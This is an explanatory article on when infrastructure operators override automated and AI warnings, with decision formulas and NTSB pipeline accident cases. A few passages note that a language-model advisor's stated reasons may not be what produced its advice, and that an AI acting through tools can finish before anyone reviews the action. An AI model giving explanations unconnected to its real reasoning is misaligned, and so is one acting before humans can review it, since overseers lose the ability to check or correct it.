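# Overriding automated and AI warnings about infrastructure: how people decide, how they are judged and who pays for mistakes

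## What does it mean to override an advisory system?

People who run pipelines, dams, tunnels, railways and power grids work with automated systems that warn them of danger, and sometimes they carry on in spite of a warning. In an invented case, a woman in a pipeline control room gets a leak warning at 02:40 for a forty-kilometre stretch of line. She started a pump at the upstream end ten minutes ago, and twice this month a pump start has set off the same warning when there was no leak. If she stops the line, a crew has to drive out in the dark and a refinery will run short of oil by morning, but if there is a leak, every minute of pumping puts more oil into the fields beside a village. She judges that the pump start set off the warning and keeps the line running.

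An advisory system warns or recommends but leaves the action to a person. Overriding it means deciding to act against a warning or recommendation one has received. An operator who carries on despite a leak warning has overridden the system, but the term does not imply that she decided well or badly. That depends on how likely a leak was and on the stopping threshold, which is the probability of danger above which stopping costs less, on average, than carrying on.

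Here, the operator is the woman at the desk, and the owner is the company or public body that owns or runs the line. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 195.2 Definitions* (2011), however, reserves "operator" for whoever owns or operates the pipeline and calls the individual in the control room the "controller". A duty that a US pipeline rule puts on "the operator" therefore normally falls on a company.

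### Advice and interlocks

An interlock acts without waiting for a person, for example by stopping a pump. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' process-safety glossary describes it as a protective response that begins when some condition goes out of limits. Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, an alarm that counts as protection against a major accident needs sensors, a device that announces the alarm, equipment that makes the plant safe, and an operator response that is "not automated". If the sensor operated a valve directly, the system would be an interlock.

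*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A leak alarm gathers and analyses information, and a system that recommends closing valve 12 also chooses an action, but only an interlock closes the valve.

Many plants have both an alarm and an automatic interlock behind it, so engineers can include the operator's response when they calculate how reliable the interlock must be. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2018) gives the example of an interlock that would have to meet level 2 on the industry's scale of safety reliability on its own, but for which level 1 may be enough if designers count on an alarm in front of it. The lower level is enough only if the operator does what the alarm calls for. If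 she doesn't, that layer of protection has failed and the plant depends on the next one, whether she was asleep or had weighed the evidence and disagreed.

Designers don't count on operators to respond to every alarm. Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands (2016), in *Getting the most from your safety alarms*, reproduce planning figures from an international safety standard in which an operator fails to respond to 10% of alarms. For people under stress, the figure is 50% to 100%. A well-designed alarm with its own separate display might reduce failures to 1%, though they consider that hard to achieve in practice.

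Some dangers develop too quickly for a person to respond. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, assigns routine operation and instantaneous physical stabilisation to full automation but keeps people in authority over high-consequence decisions. It also recommends that any highly autonomous system remain interruptible. Under this division of labour, overrides will occur mostly in slower, higher-consequence decisions.

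### Four kinds of advice

Advisory systems differ in how they arrive at a warning, and so in what an operator can check before she decides.

The oldest kind of advisory system is the fixed-threshold alarm, which sounds when a measurement crosses a set value, such as when pressure drops below a certain number of bar or water rises above a mark on a dam. Anyone can read the rule, and a second gauge will often show whether the reading is right, but the rule doesn't identify the cause. Fialkowski and colleagues report that ISA defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that calls for a timely response. Low pressure is an abnormal condition whether the pipe has a hole in it or somebody opened a valve.

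A second technique compares measurements with an estimate from a physical model. Leak-detection software on pipelines commonly uses flow and pressure to calculate how much liquid the line should contain, and warns when the meters disagree. US regulations call such software computational pipeline monitoring. Under the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations, it alerts a person to a "possible pipeline operating anomaly that may be indicative of a commodity release". An alert therefore leaves it uncertain whether there is an anomaly and, if there is, whether a leak caused it. The operator in the invented case accepted that the numbers did not balance, but she had an innocent explanation for it.

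A learned model takes its rule from patterns in past data instead of from a person who wrote it down, and produces, say, a probability that a power line will overload within the hour. An operator can rarely trace that probability to a cause she can inspect. She can compare the model's past predictions with what happened, if somebody has kept them, but that record can become a poor guide when the grid or the weather changes from what was in the training data. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent for power grids, proposed by Marot and others, that sends the operator an alarm in advance when confidence in its proposed action is low.

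The newest kind is a written recommendation from a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. It might read: "Shut down segment 4. The pressure pattern resembles the valve failure of last March." Unlike with a siren, the operator can ask follow-up questions. But she may be unable to tell whether the stated reason played any part in producing the recommendation. Written advice can also be vaguer than a siren. If the recommendation is to "consider reducing flow" and she reduces it by a tenth, it is hard to say whether she followed it.

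Some advisory tools don't give a single recommendation that an operator could override. GridOptions, which supports the people who run electricity transmission networks, presents evidence for and against a range of possible actions, so an operator who chooses any of them is not overriding the tool.

Even with a plain warning, people have more options than obeying or refusing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, lists actions an overseer can take, including correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case and escalating a decision. The pipeline operator could have lowered the pressure or phoned a colleague. Checking first is often sensible, but if the pumps keep running, the operator is also overriding the warning for as long as the check lasts.

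### Warnings that nobody overrode

A person overrides a warning when she receives it, understands it and decides not to follow it. Accident stories tend to say that people "ignored the warnings" even when one of these conditions was missing. Gaube and colleagues set out conditions for effective oversight that help to sort the cases: the information must be available, and the person must notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act and have a workable action to take.

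An operator overrides a leak warning when she understands that the line might be leaking and decides to run it anyway. She hasn't overridden it if she never saw it, because it didn't reach the screen or was the sixtieth line of a list that nobody could have read in time. She also hasn't overridden it if she mistook it for a warning about a different section that was already empty. The remedies differ too, because a better display doesn't help an operator who read the message correctly and didn't believe it.

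No one overrode a warning before the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005, because the control room received none from the two devices meant to stop a tank from overfilling. *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, the joint regulator for major accident hazards, describes how both failed. One was an advisory gauge with three alarm levels, and the other was an interlock, a separate high-level switch that would close the incoming valves. At 03:05 the gauge display stopped changing while the petrol kept rising, so none of the alarms could sound. The switch did not work because it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and the contractor's staff had left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was an anti-tampering device. Petrol was spilling from the roof of the tank by 05:37, and the vapour cloud exploded just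 after 06:01, injuring more than 40 people.

The gauge had already been sticking from time to time since a service that August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt with it effectively. This earlier signal is closer to a warning that people passed on but nobody acted on, which is the hardest case to classify. If an engineer reports a crack and her manager reads the report and decides to keep the tunnel open, the manager has overridden the warning but the engineer has not. If the report sits unread, there may have been no decision at all, even if the delay is blameworthy. US pipeline companies must settle part of this beforehand. eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management* requires them to define the roles of anyone with authority to direct or supersede a controller's technical actions.

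Silenced alarms are hard to place in these groups. Someone who mutes a troublesome sensor on Monday has decided in advance about a warning that would have come on Thursday, and the operator on duty that day doesn't override the warning because they never see it. The same US rule requires companies to identify, at least once a month, the safety-related points where someone has inhibited an alarm or where there have been false alarms.

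### False alarms, misses and the four outcomes

A false alarm is a warning given when there is no danger, and a miss is a danger that draws no warning, as at Buncefield. For a given instrument, reducing one increases the other. A leak detector set to react to smaller imbalances will catch smaller leaks but also give more false alarms when pumps start.

False alarms weaken an advisory system because people learn to respond to it less, whereas an interlock that has tripped needlessly ten times will still trip on the eleventh. Fialkowski and colleagues say that as the share of false alarms rises from zero towards 50 per cent, operators lose confidence and their response falls towards zero. They offer this as practitioners' judgement, without measurements. The opposite habit, automation bias, means following automated advice without enough checking. It is a form of what Parasuraman and Riley,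 in *Humans and Automation*, called "misuse", meaning over-reliance on automation. There was a trace of it in Buncefield's control room, where staff were used to working to the alarms and so took a silent alarm as a sign that the tank was safe.

Once a warning has arrived, the operator follows it or overrides it, and the danger is there or it isn't.

| | Danger present | Danger absent |
|---|---|---|
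| **Operator follows the warning** | Accident averted. Outsiders see a shutdown. | Needless shutdown. Outsiders see a shutdown. |
| **Operator overrides the warning** | Accident, or a lucky escape. Outsiders see the accident. | Correct override. Outsiders see an ordinary day. |

The outcomes in the top row are hard to learn from because a disaster averted and a needless shutdown can look exactly alike. How alike they look depends on the danger. If a pipe is leaking, a crew can still dig it up and find the hole after the pumps stop. But if an operator cuts the current because a model predicts that a power line will overheat, the line stays cool and customers complain about the lost supply whether or not the prediction was right.

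In the bottom row, only failures attract attention. Suppose a company's operators receive 200 leak warnings over some years, four of them true. They stop the line for 50 warnings, including three of the true ones, and override the other 150, one of which is a real leak. The inquiry, the newspapers and the court will examine that one, and anybody who studies published accidents will find that every override on file was a mistake, although 149 out of 150 were correct. But those 149 don't show that the operators' policy was good either, because one ruptured line may cost more than 149 unnecessary shutdowns.

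A record of each override, made at the time, would reveal the missing cases if it included the warning, the decision, the reasons and the person who decided. Even with such a record, nobody can know what would have happened if a power line that was switched off had been left on.

### Who stands to gain or lose

The operator makes the decision alone at 02:40, but others bear most of the financial risk and nearly all of the physical danger. She risks her job, perhaps prosecution and, at some sites, her life. A shutdown immediately costs the owner revenue, while a spill would cost it far more. Customers such as the refinery lose supply if she stops pumping, so they benefit when she correctly overrides a warning. People near the line gain almost nothing from uninterrupted pumping and could lose their health or homes in a spill. An insurer may have to pay for the spill without having any say in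 the decision. The supplier of the warning system risks its reputation either way, since false alarms annoy its clients and missed leaks can lead to court cases. The state sets the rules and may end up paying for the emergency response and any other costs that nobody else can be made to cover.

These interests are hard to separate after an accident. After the Buncefield fire, the criminal court fined the company that managed the site day to day a total of £2.6 million. It also fined the joint venture that formally operated the site and a neighbouring pipeline company. The court convicted the switch's supplier and the maintenance contractor too, and fined them £1,000 each.

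### How far the older cases reach

Few overrides of modern AI in infrastructure have been documented, partly because few such systems have been in use. In 2025, Leyli-abadi and colleagues described GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool to enter service in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. Some of the machine-learning work they reviewed on rerouting trains was still being done in simulators. Where such tools are in use, a correct override is easy to miss because nothing unusual happens afterwards, as the table shows. Most of the evidence therefore comes from threshold alarms, instruments and physical models.

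That evidence applies directly to the parts of the problem that have not changed. An operator who has heard the same false alarm twice this month is in much the same position whatever system produced it, and so is a manager who must choose between a certain loss now and an uncertain one later. *SoK* (2026), a review of security risks from advanced AI in critical infrastructure, divides control failures into those inherited from earlier automation, those that large general-purpose models intensify, and those that are new. Old accidents are good evidence about inherited failures and a reasonable starting point for intensified ones, such as misplaced trust.

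They are poor evidence about the rest. A pressure alarm can't give reasons in fluent sentences, as some AI systems can. A fixed limit also stays as it was when engineers tested it, although operating conditions may change around it. Gaube and colleagues point out that people overseeing AI often have to interpret probabilistic signals that change over time, whereas older automation gave them deterministic ones. *SoK* adds that a system acting through software tools can finish before anyone has reviewed the action, whereas the operator at 02:40 had time to think about her pump.

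## When is it right to override a warning?

An operator is right to override a warning when the probability that it is true is below the threshold for stopping, even if the warning later proves true. Simple formulas give both the probability and the threshold.

### The chance that the alarm is true

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives this chance from three inputs. The base rate, *b*, is how often the danger is present. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of dangers that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of safe periods in which it sounds.

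chance that the alarm is true = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A hypothetical leak detector monitors a pipeline where danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 periods. It detects 95% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe periods. Over 100,000 periods, the alarm would sound in 95 of the 100 dangerous periods and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7%, would be true.

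This happens because leaks are rare, and it happens with other rare dangers too. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, found that only a small proportion of a car's collision warnings would be true even if the system had a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate. Analysts at IDA, a US defence research institute, point out that developers and operators can therefore disagree about the same detector. Developers look at *d* and *f*, which may both be excellent, while operators notice how many of the alarms they receive are true.

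Tests can make an alarm system look more reliable than it will be in use if faults are more common in the tests. In an experiment described in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, 90% of the alarms from the better of two systems were correct, but half of the products inspected were faulty. If only 1 in 1,000 had been faulty, about 0.9% of that system's alarms would have been correct.

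When a danger is rare, reducing false alarms makes warnings much more reliable than catching the last few misses does. In the invented example, perfect detection would raise the chance that a warning is correct from 8.7% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

### The stopping threshold

Let *S* be the cost of a needless stop and *L* the loss that stopping would avoid if the danger is real. If the probability of danger is *p*, stopping wastes (1 − *p*)*S* on average and carrying on loses *pL*. Stopping is cheaper when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, which is the same as

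*p* > *S* / (*S* + *L*)

Suppose a needless stop costs $0.2 million and ignoring a real leak causes $50 million of avoidable damage. The operator should then stop if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.2/50.2, or 0.4%. At 8.7%, the operator should stop even though more than nine alarms in ten are false. Carrying on would cost an average of $4.3 million per alarm, compared with $0.18 million for stopping. Overriding every alarm would make sense only if the avoidable damage from a real leak were below about $2.1 million.

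Doctors use the same formula to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic medical threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing *B* with *L* and *H* with *S* gives *S*/(*S* + *L*).

*L* includes only the damage that stopping can still prevent. If most of the oil has already escaped and a shutdown would prevent only $5 million of the damage, the threshold rises to 3.8%. *S* should include both lost revenue and any loss of trust in later alarms.

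### Who bears the loss

The 0.4% threshold is based on everyone's losses. Suppose the owner pays the whole cost of a needless stop but only a tenth of the $50 million, with neighbours, insurers and the state paying the rest. The owner's threshold is then 0.2/5.2, or 3.8%. This owner would still stop the line at a probability of 8.7%, but at 2% would save money on average by carrying on, at other people's expense.

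Most of the operator's losses from a wrong decision aren't financial. Suppose a needless stop causes her 1 unit of trouble and a missed danger causes her 5. She then stops only if the probability of danger is above 1/6, or 16.7%, so at 8.7% she carries on. If she has calculated the probability correctly, better training in statistics won't change her decision. It would change if a needless stop caused her less than about half a unit of trouble, for instance because her managers no longer reprimanded her for one. It would also change if a missed danger caused her more than about 10.5 units, but an operator who already risks her job and prosecution may have little more to lose.

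When a manager makes the decision on an owner's behalf, the manager can also be more cautious than the owner. *Quantifying the benefit of SHM* (Bolognani, Verzobio and colleagues, 2018), a paper on structural health monitoring, describes an invented accident at a real footbridge at Princeton University. A truck hits the bridge, and a manager must use a strain sensor's reading to decide whether to close it. Closing it for a month costs $139,800 and a failure costs $881,600. The owner has many structures and treats the loss as an ordinary expense. The manager is responsible for this bridge alone and considers a failure twice as bad as the owner does. He therefore closes the bridge at a lower reading than the owner would, although they agree on the probabilities and the dollar costs.

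### Where to set the alarm

The bridge also illustrates signal detection theory, which describes how people or instruments distinguish a signal from noise. The theory treats readings in safe and dangerous conditions as two overlapping curves. Sensitivity is the distance between the curves, and the criterion is the reading at which the alarm sounds. Moving the criterion reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. A better instrument moves the curves further apart, which can reduce both.

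For the Princeton bridge, Bolognani and colleagues assume that sensor readings centre on zero if the structure is undamaged, with a standard deviation of 300 microstrain (millionths of the original length), and on 1,000 if it is damaged, with a standard deviation of 600. They also assume that the manager and owner both put the chance of damage at 30% before looking at the sensor.

| Close the bridge above | Chance of damage at that reading | Share of damaged bridges closed | Share of undamaged bridges closed |
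|---|---|---|---|
| 170 microstrain (manager's choice) | 9% | 92% | 29% |
| 310 microstrain (owner's choice) | 16% | 87% | 15% |
| 540 microstrain (damage as likely as not) | 50% | 78% | 4% |

Neither of them waits until damage is more likely than not. In a variant of the story with a 55% prior chance of damage, a manager who likes to gamble keeps the bridge open until the sensor reads 423 microstrain, while the owner would close it at 70. Without a sensor, both would close it, so the owner would pay about $10,600 to stop this manager from using the monitoring system.

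### A second alarm

How much a second detector's alarm raises the chance of danger depends on whether its errors are independent of the first detector's. In the invented pipeline example, an independent detector with the same error rates would sound in about 90 of the 95 periods with a true alarm but in only 10 of the 999 with a false one. The chance of danger would rise from 8.7% to about 90%, so even the operator with a threshold of 16.7% would stop.

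If both alarms use the same faulty sensor, the second adds no information and the chance of danger stays at 8.7%. Many real pairs share some of their errors but not all. Suppose the second detector still catches 95% of dangers but also sounds in half of the first one's false alarms. The chance of danger is then about 15%, and the operator carries on despite two alarms.

If an independent detector gives no warning, the chance falls to about 0.5%. That is still just above the threshold based on everybody's losses, but well below the one based on the owner's losses alone.

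A shared cause can make several instruments miss a real danger, just as it can make them raise the same false alarm. In December 2005, pumps overfilled the upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri and the dam broke. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), a report for the US energy regulator, describes how the pressure instruments that measured the water level sat in one pipe, which nobody had firmly anchored to the dam's face. The Missouri regulator's staff found that the level sensors had broken free, Water Power Magazine reported. Another instrument in the same pipe would have moved with it. The plant's separate emergency system had sensors too, but they were too high to be effective. The sensors failed to alert staff, so nobody had a warning to override.

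Repeated alarms, like those at San Pedro Bay in California, may all have the same cause. If a faulty meter set off the first alarm and nobody has repaired it, the fifth adds very little evidence of a real problem.

A second AI model's advice isn't necessarily independent either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 15 small models tended to misjudge the same quantities in the same direction, and that models from the same family were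 not detectably more alike than others. Getting the second opinion from a different supplier's model may therefore do little to make it independent.

Taking a vote among models doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, at 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. These were tests of knowledge and estimation, not of infrastructure warnings, so the figures can't be used directly in a calculation about a pipeline. But they are a good reason not to multiply the odds as if two models were independent.

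### What the operator knows and the system does not

The 8.7% is an average over all alarms. An operator who knows something relevant about a particular alarm can judge it better than by relying on the average, provided the system hasn't already taken that information into account.

An innocent explanation for an alarm lowers the chance of danger but rarely reduces it to zero. Suppose that, as in the case at 02:40, she has recently started a pump, and that the detector gives a false alarm in 30% of safe periods just after a pump start. The chance that the alarm is true falls to about 0.3%, slightly below the threshold of 0.4%, so she has a narrow case for overriding it, even though the pump start makes false alarms thirty times as common. But a pump start also raises the pressure, which might itself cause a leak. If leaks are twice as likely in those periods, the chance is about 0.6% and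 she should stop after all.

People don't always give their own information the right weight. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Balakrishnan and others in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. Knowing what information the algorithm lacks may help. In the child-protection agency studied in *Better Together?* (2025), the algorithm used only a family's history, and staff alone saw the current concerns. The study suggests this division may have helped staff and the algorithm complement each other. Similarly, a pipeline operator needs to know whether the leak software receives the pump signals.

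### Checking before deciding

Often the best response to a warning is to check it before deciding whether to stop. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor who can order a test should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test in between.

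In the pipeline example, suppose the operator can lower the pressure and send someone to look, at a cost of $20,000. If there is a leak, it does another $1 million of damage before the inspector finds it. Assuming the inspection is always right, checking is the cheapest choice when the chance of a leak is between 0.04% and 15%. After a single alarm, the chance is 8.7%, and checking costs about $107,000 on average, compared with about $183,000 for stopping at once. After two independent alarms, the chance is 90%, and she should stop without waiting. When the alarm follows a pump start, the chance is 0.3%, and she should check, although overriding the alarm would be the better choice if no cheap inspection were available.

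*A decision framework for selecting information-transfer strategies in population-based SHM* (2023) describes the value of information as the price someone would pay to learn an uncertain state before deciding. For a single alarm here, that price is at most $183,000, the average cost of stopping without knowing whether there is a leak. The cost of delay quickly offsets this value. If a leak would do more than about $1.9 million of damage during the inspection, she should stop first and inspect afterwards. Lowering the pressure helps because it reduces that damage.

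Delay can also make the safer option unavailable. *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (Marzocchi and Woo, 2009) considers officials who have reached their threshold for evacuating the area around Vesuvius but want to wait for the next scientific bulletin. When the threat is as likely to fall as to rise, they should evacuate now if waiting would leave more than an extra 10% of the population unable to get out in time. With good roads a delay might be acceptable, but around Naples traffic could trap too many people. While an eruption is still unlikely, cheap preparations such as putting emergency services on alert can be worthwhile.

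### Uncertain probabilities and lives at stake

Nobody knows the base rate of a rare failure precisely, but the decision may not require a precise figure. With the invented detector and the full $50 million at stake, stopping is right unless danger is rarer than about 1 in 24,000 periods. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 could therefore be twenty times too high without changing the decision. The operator with a threshold of 16.7% has much less room for error, since she should carry on if danger is present in 1 of 1,000 periods but stop if it is present in 1 of 400. If plausible estimates lead to different decisions, the formula can't settle the matter, and a cheap check becomes more attractive.

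When people may die, *L* has to include the value of their lives. Marzocchi and Woo start from an Italian offer of €30,000 to families who moved away from Vesuvius, or about €8,600 per person. They estimate that a long-term resident has roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implies that the authorities would pay about €860,000 to save a life. They round this down to €800,000 and put the cost of a three-month evacuation at €8,000 per person, or 1% of the value of a life. If evacuating would save one in ten residents in an eruption, it is justified once the probability of an eruption exceeds 10%. At that threshold, no eruption would follow nine out of ten evacuations.

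Doubling the value of a life would halve the threshold to 5%. The estimated 1% chance of death is based on three large eruptions in 2,000 years and on simulations of where the hot flows would go. Marzocchi and Woo call the estimate "only indicative". The offer also measures what a government was prepared to spend, which may be much less than residents would want for accepting the risk.

Even with an agreed value for a life, the formula adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. The average loss could be low while a small crew working in a tunnel faces a high risk. Marzocchi and Woo note that authorities limit individual risk because it is unfair to expose particular workers to excessive danger, whatever the benefit to the economy. Under such a limit, an operator may have to stop work even when carrying on would be the better choice according to the formula.

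## What happened when pipeline operators took leak alarms for false ones?

In three US accidents between 2010 and 2023, operators kept pumping oil into broken pipelines because they thought the signs of a leak had another cause. At Marshall, Michigan, and San Pedro Bay, California, leak-detection software raised repeated alarms. At Main Pass, off Louisiana, no alarm sounded, and an operator had to interpret unusual readings himself. All three control rooms used conventional instruments and calculations, not AI in today's sense. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined each case.

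### How the software detects a leak

Leak-detection software compares the metered flows with an estimate, based on pressure and temperature, of how much the amount of oil in the line has changed. Whatever it can't account for is the imbalance:

imbalance = oil in − oil out − increase in the oil held in the line

If 1,000 barrels enter a pipeline in an hour, 940 leave and the amount in the line rises by 50, then 10 barrels are missing. Measurements are never exact, so leak-detection software raises an alarm only when the imbalance passes a set limit. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) describes the system at Marshall, which had five-minute, twenty-minute and two-hour alarms. A large leak set off the five-minute alarm, but a small one took longer to detect.

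The method works best when oil flows steadily. After a pump starts, oil enters one end of the line for some minutes before any comes out the other. After a shutdown, the flow stops and the alarm clears, even if oil is still draining through a hole.

Column separation can look very much like a leak. It occurs when the pressure in part of the line falls so low that the oil starts to vaporise, and a gap filled with vapour opens in the liquid. This usually happens on high ground, where the pressure is lowest, and often when operators start or stop a line. When they resume pumping, oil fills the gap instead of coming out at the far end. More oil goes in than comes out, and the pressure beyond the gap stays low, as also happens when the pipe has a hole.

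A gap has a limited volume, however, so once oil fills it, the pressure recovers and the flows match again. This won't happen if the pipe has burst. Column separation doesn't rule out a leak either, because oil escaping through a hole leaves a gap. An analyst can therefore correctly identify column separation and still miss the rupture that caused it.

### Marshall, Michigan, 2010

The Canadian company Enbridge owned Line 6B, which carried about 11.9 million gallons of crude oil a day across Michigan to Sarnia, Ontario. Operators controlled the pipeline from Edmonton, Alberta. At 17:58 on 25 July 2010, an operator was in the last minute of shutting it down for a planned ten-hour stoppage when it burst in a wetland near the Marshall pumping station. The station stopped automatically and three alarms appeared almost at once. By 18:03 the operator had received several more, including a five-minute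 leak alarm.

Each shift had an analyst who interpreted alarms from the leak software. At 18:05 the analyst told the operator that column separation near Marshall had caused this one. The alarm cleared within minutes, and the operator and the colleague mentoring him stopped worrying about the low pressure, although the pressure at Marshall stayed at zero. The alarm had cleared because the oil had stopped flowing. The analysts' supervisor later told investigators that this effect was common knowledge, but neither the control room's procedures nor the analysts' mentioned it.

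Enbridge's rules required an immediate shutdown and an emergency call to field staff when there were three signs of a leak. The operator had a sudden pressure drop, a station that had shut itself down and a leak alarm. He was already stopping the line, but because the signs were misdiagnosed, nobody went to look for a leak that evening.

The night shift took over between 20:00 and 20:30. Enbridge specified what people had to tell their successors but didn't require a written record. The night operator said nobody told him about the alarms. He knew that another station, at Niles, was closed for an inspection, so he expected a difficult start and had an innocent explanation for low pressure before he saw any evidence of a leak.

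He started the line at 04:04, and another five-minute alarm appeared at 04:12. The night analyst, who had spent twenty years as an operator, also diagnosed column separation. He then realised that the software wasn't set up for the closed station and was using the wrong pressures there. This fault was a reason to trust the alarms less, but it didn't explain the pressure just downstream of Marshall, which was below 1 pound per square inch at 04:24 and had been as high as 486 just before the accident.

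Enbridge had a rule for this situation. When another of its lines burst at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, in 1991, staff blamed column separation and faulty instruments and kept pumping for more than an hour. The company then told operators to stop a line if they couldn't explain an abnormal condition within ten minutes. The same limit applied to suspected column separation. Field staff then had to check for a leak, and restarting the line required a supervisor's permission.

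The crew used a draft procedure to get round the ten-minute limit. It was for starting a line with a known gap, and it began the ten minutes only after the estimated time needed to fill the gap. According to one operator, staff had used it once before, on a line they had deliberately drained into tanks. They knew then that there was a gap and why, but on Line 6B they were guessing. The draft also required the estimate before the start, but the shift lead, who managed the operators, made his estimate of about 20 minutes while the pumps were running.

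This estimate at least allowed a fair test of the diagnosis, because the pressure should have recovered once the gap was full. It hadn't by 05:00. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at Sarnia had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. The operator told the terminal that either the line had drained out or "I'm leaking". The shift lead had him stop pumping at 05:03. Under another company procedure, a difference of more than 10% between what went in and what came out counted as a confirmed leak.

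At 06:35, a second shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, who said they could either treat the alarms as a leak or treat them as column separation and try again. The analyst called the alarms "false", and the supervisor favoured another attempt. The Sarnia terminal's operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak that morning and the analyst had dismissed it. The second run lasted from 07:20 to 07:52. There were more alarms, the pressure never rose above 4 pounds per square inch, and the night operator said afterwards that it looked like a leak to him.

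The evening crew had misread the warning, but by 06:35 the people making the decision had considered a leak and chosen to restart anyway, so the second restart was an override.

They went wrong by treating an unreliable alarm as a false one. Column separation does make this kind of software unreliable, and analysts were instructed to report that and leave the decision to the operator. But the control room expected the analyst to declare each alarm "valid" or "false". An unreliable alarm is weak evidence either way, so the decision should have depended on the other evidence, which here was the near-zero pressure and the missing oil. The NTSB concluded that staff had given the analyst's interpretation more weight than these reliable signs.

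They also relied on the wrong base rate. Column separation was a common cause of alarms across Enbridge's network, and the night analyst said it accounted for three of the five calls he received in a typical shift. But Line 6B had only three such alarms on record in the previous year or so, none of them near Marshall. The land there is fairly flat, rising at most 100 feet before the next station. Separation was therefore an unlikely explanation there, but nobody checked the elevation profile or the alarm history before accepting it.

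On Monday morning a new operator went back through the data and found the pressure drop from the evening before. A shift lead asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought a computer or instrument fault was more likely, pointed out that nobody had phoned to report oil, and was content for them to start the line a third time.

People had been calling the emergency services rather than Enbridge. The first caller, at 21:25 on Sunday, reported a very strong smell of natural gas "or maybe crude oil". Firefighters searched for a gas leak and found none, and more calls followed through the night. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room had asked people around Marshall whether there was a leak. A call to the county's emergency dispatchers before 04:04 could have uncovered that first report before either restart. Instead, a gas utility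 worker phoned Enbridge at 11:17 on Monday, more than 17 hours after the rupture, to say oil was running into a creek. Operators closed valves on both sides of the break a minute later.

### San Pedro Bay, California, 2021

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline carried oil about 17 miles from a group of offshore platforms to Long Beach. Beta Offshore, a subsidiary of Amplify Energy, ran it from a control room on one of the platforms, Elly. In January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across the pipeline in a storm. Cracks slowly grew in the damaged pipe and broke through on 1 October, according to the NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024).

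The first leak alarm came at 16:10. Equipment for separating water from oil had failed that afternoon, so the line was carrying about 50% water instead of the usual 0.5%. The two operators on the platform thought the extra water had interfered with the leak software. They had also been getting alarms all day about lost communication with the shore, including six in one two-hour period. The day operator, who had slept for about two and a half hours after an 18-hour shift, thought the leak alarm was another communication fault. The NTSB later checked the alarm data and found no correlation between communication losses and leak alarms. Beta's procedure called for a monthly review of false alarms, which could have tested that assumption earlier.

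Beta's emergency procedure stated in bold red letters that operators should shut down the line if they suspected a leak or the software indicated one. They also had to close valves to isolate it. The operators left a pump running for an hour, then stopped it to let the line settle before starting it again. By 06:04 the next morning they had received eight leak alarms, stopped the pump eight times and restarted it seven times.

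After every restart, a new alarm followed within about 10 to 17 minutes. A leak would cause this, but so could a software fault that appeared only when oil was moving. The operators could not find out which it was by restarting the pump again, and if there was a leak, each restart put more oil into the sea.

A manual comparison of the meters, between about 00:20 and 02:20, was a better test because it didn't rely on the software's calculations. It showed 16 to 20 barrels an hour fewer arriving on shore than leaving the platform. At the line's average flow of roughly 167 barrels an hour, the shortfall was 10% to 12%, while Beta's limit for the manual test was 5% over an hour. The flow that night may have differed from the average, but it would have had to be about twice the average for the shortfall to be within the limit.

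The operators stopped the pump and sent a boat to look for oil along the route. Its crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and flashlights and at 05:10 reported finding nothing. A minute later the night operator restarted the pump. If a search like this would find a slick half the time when there was one, finding nothing should only halve the odds of a leak. The boat went out again after sunrise, and at 08:09 the crew reported a sheen about 60 feet wide and a mile and a half long.

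A ship's crew had already reported an oil slick to the Coast Guard at 18:30 the previous evening, and a satellite image from 18:58 showed a possible slick. Nobody told Beta, because the source of the oil was unknown.

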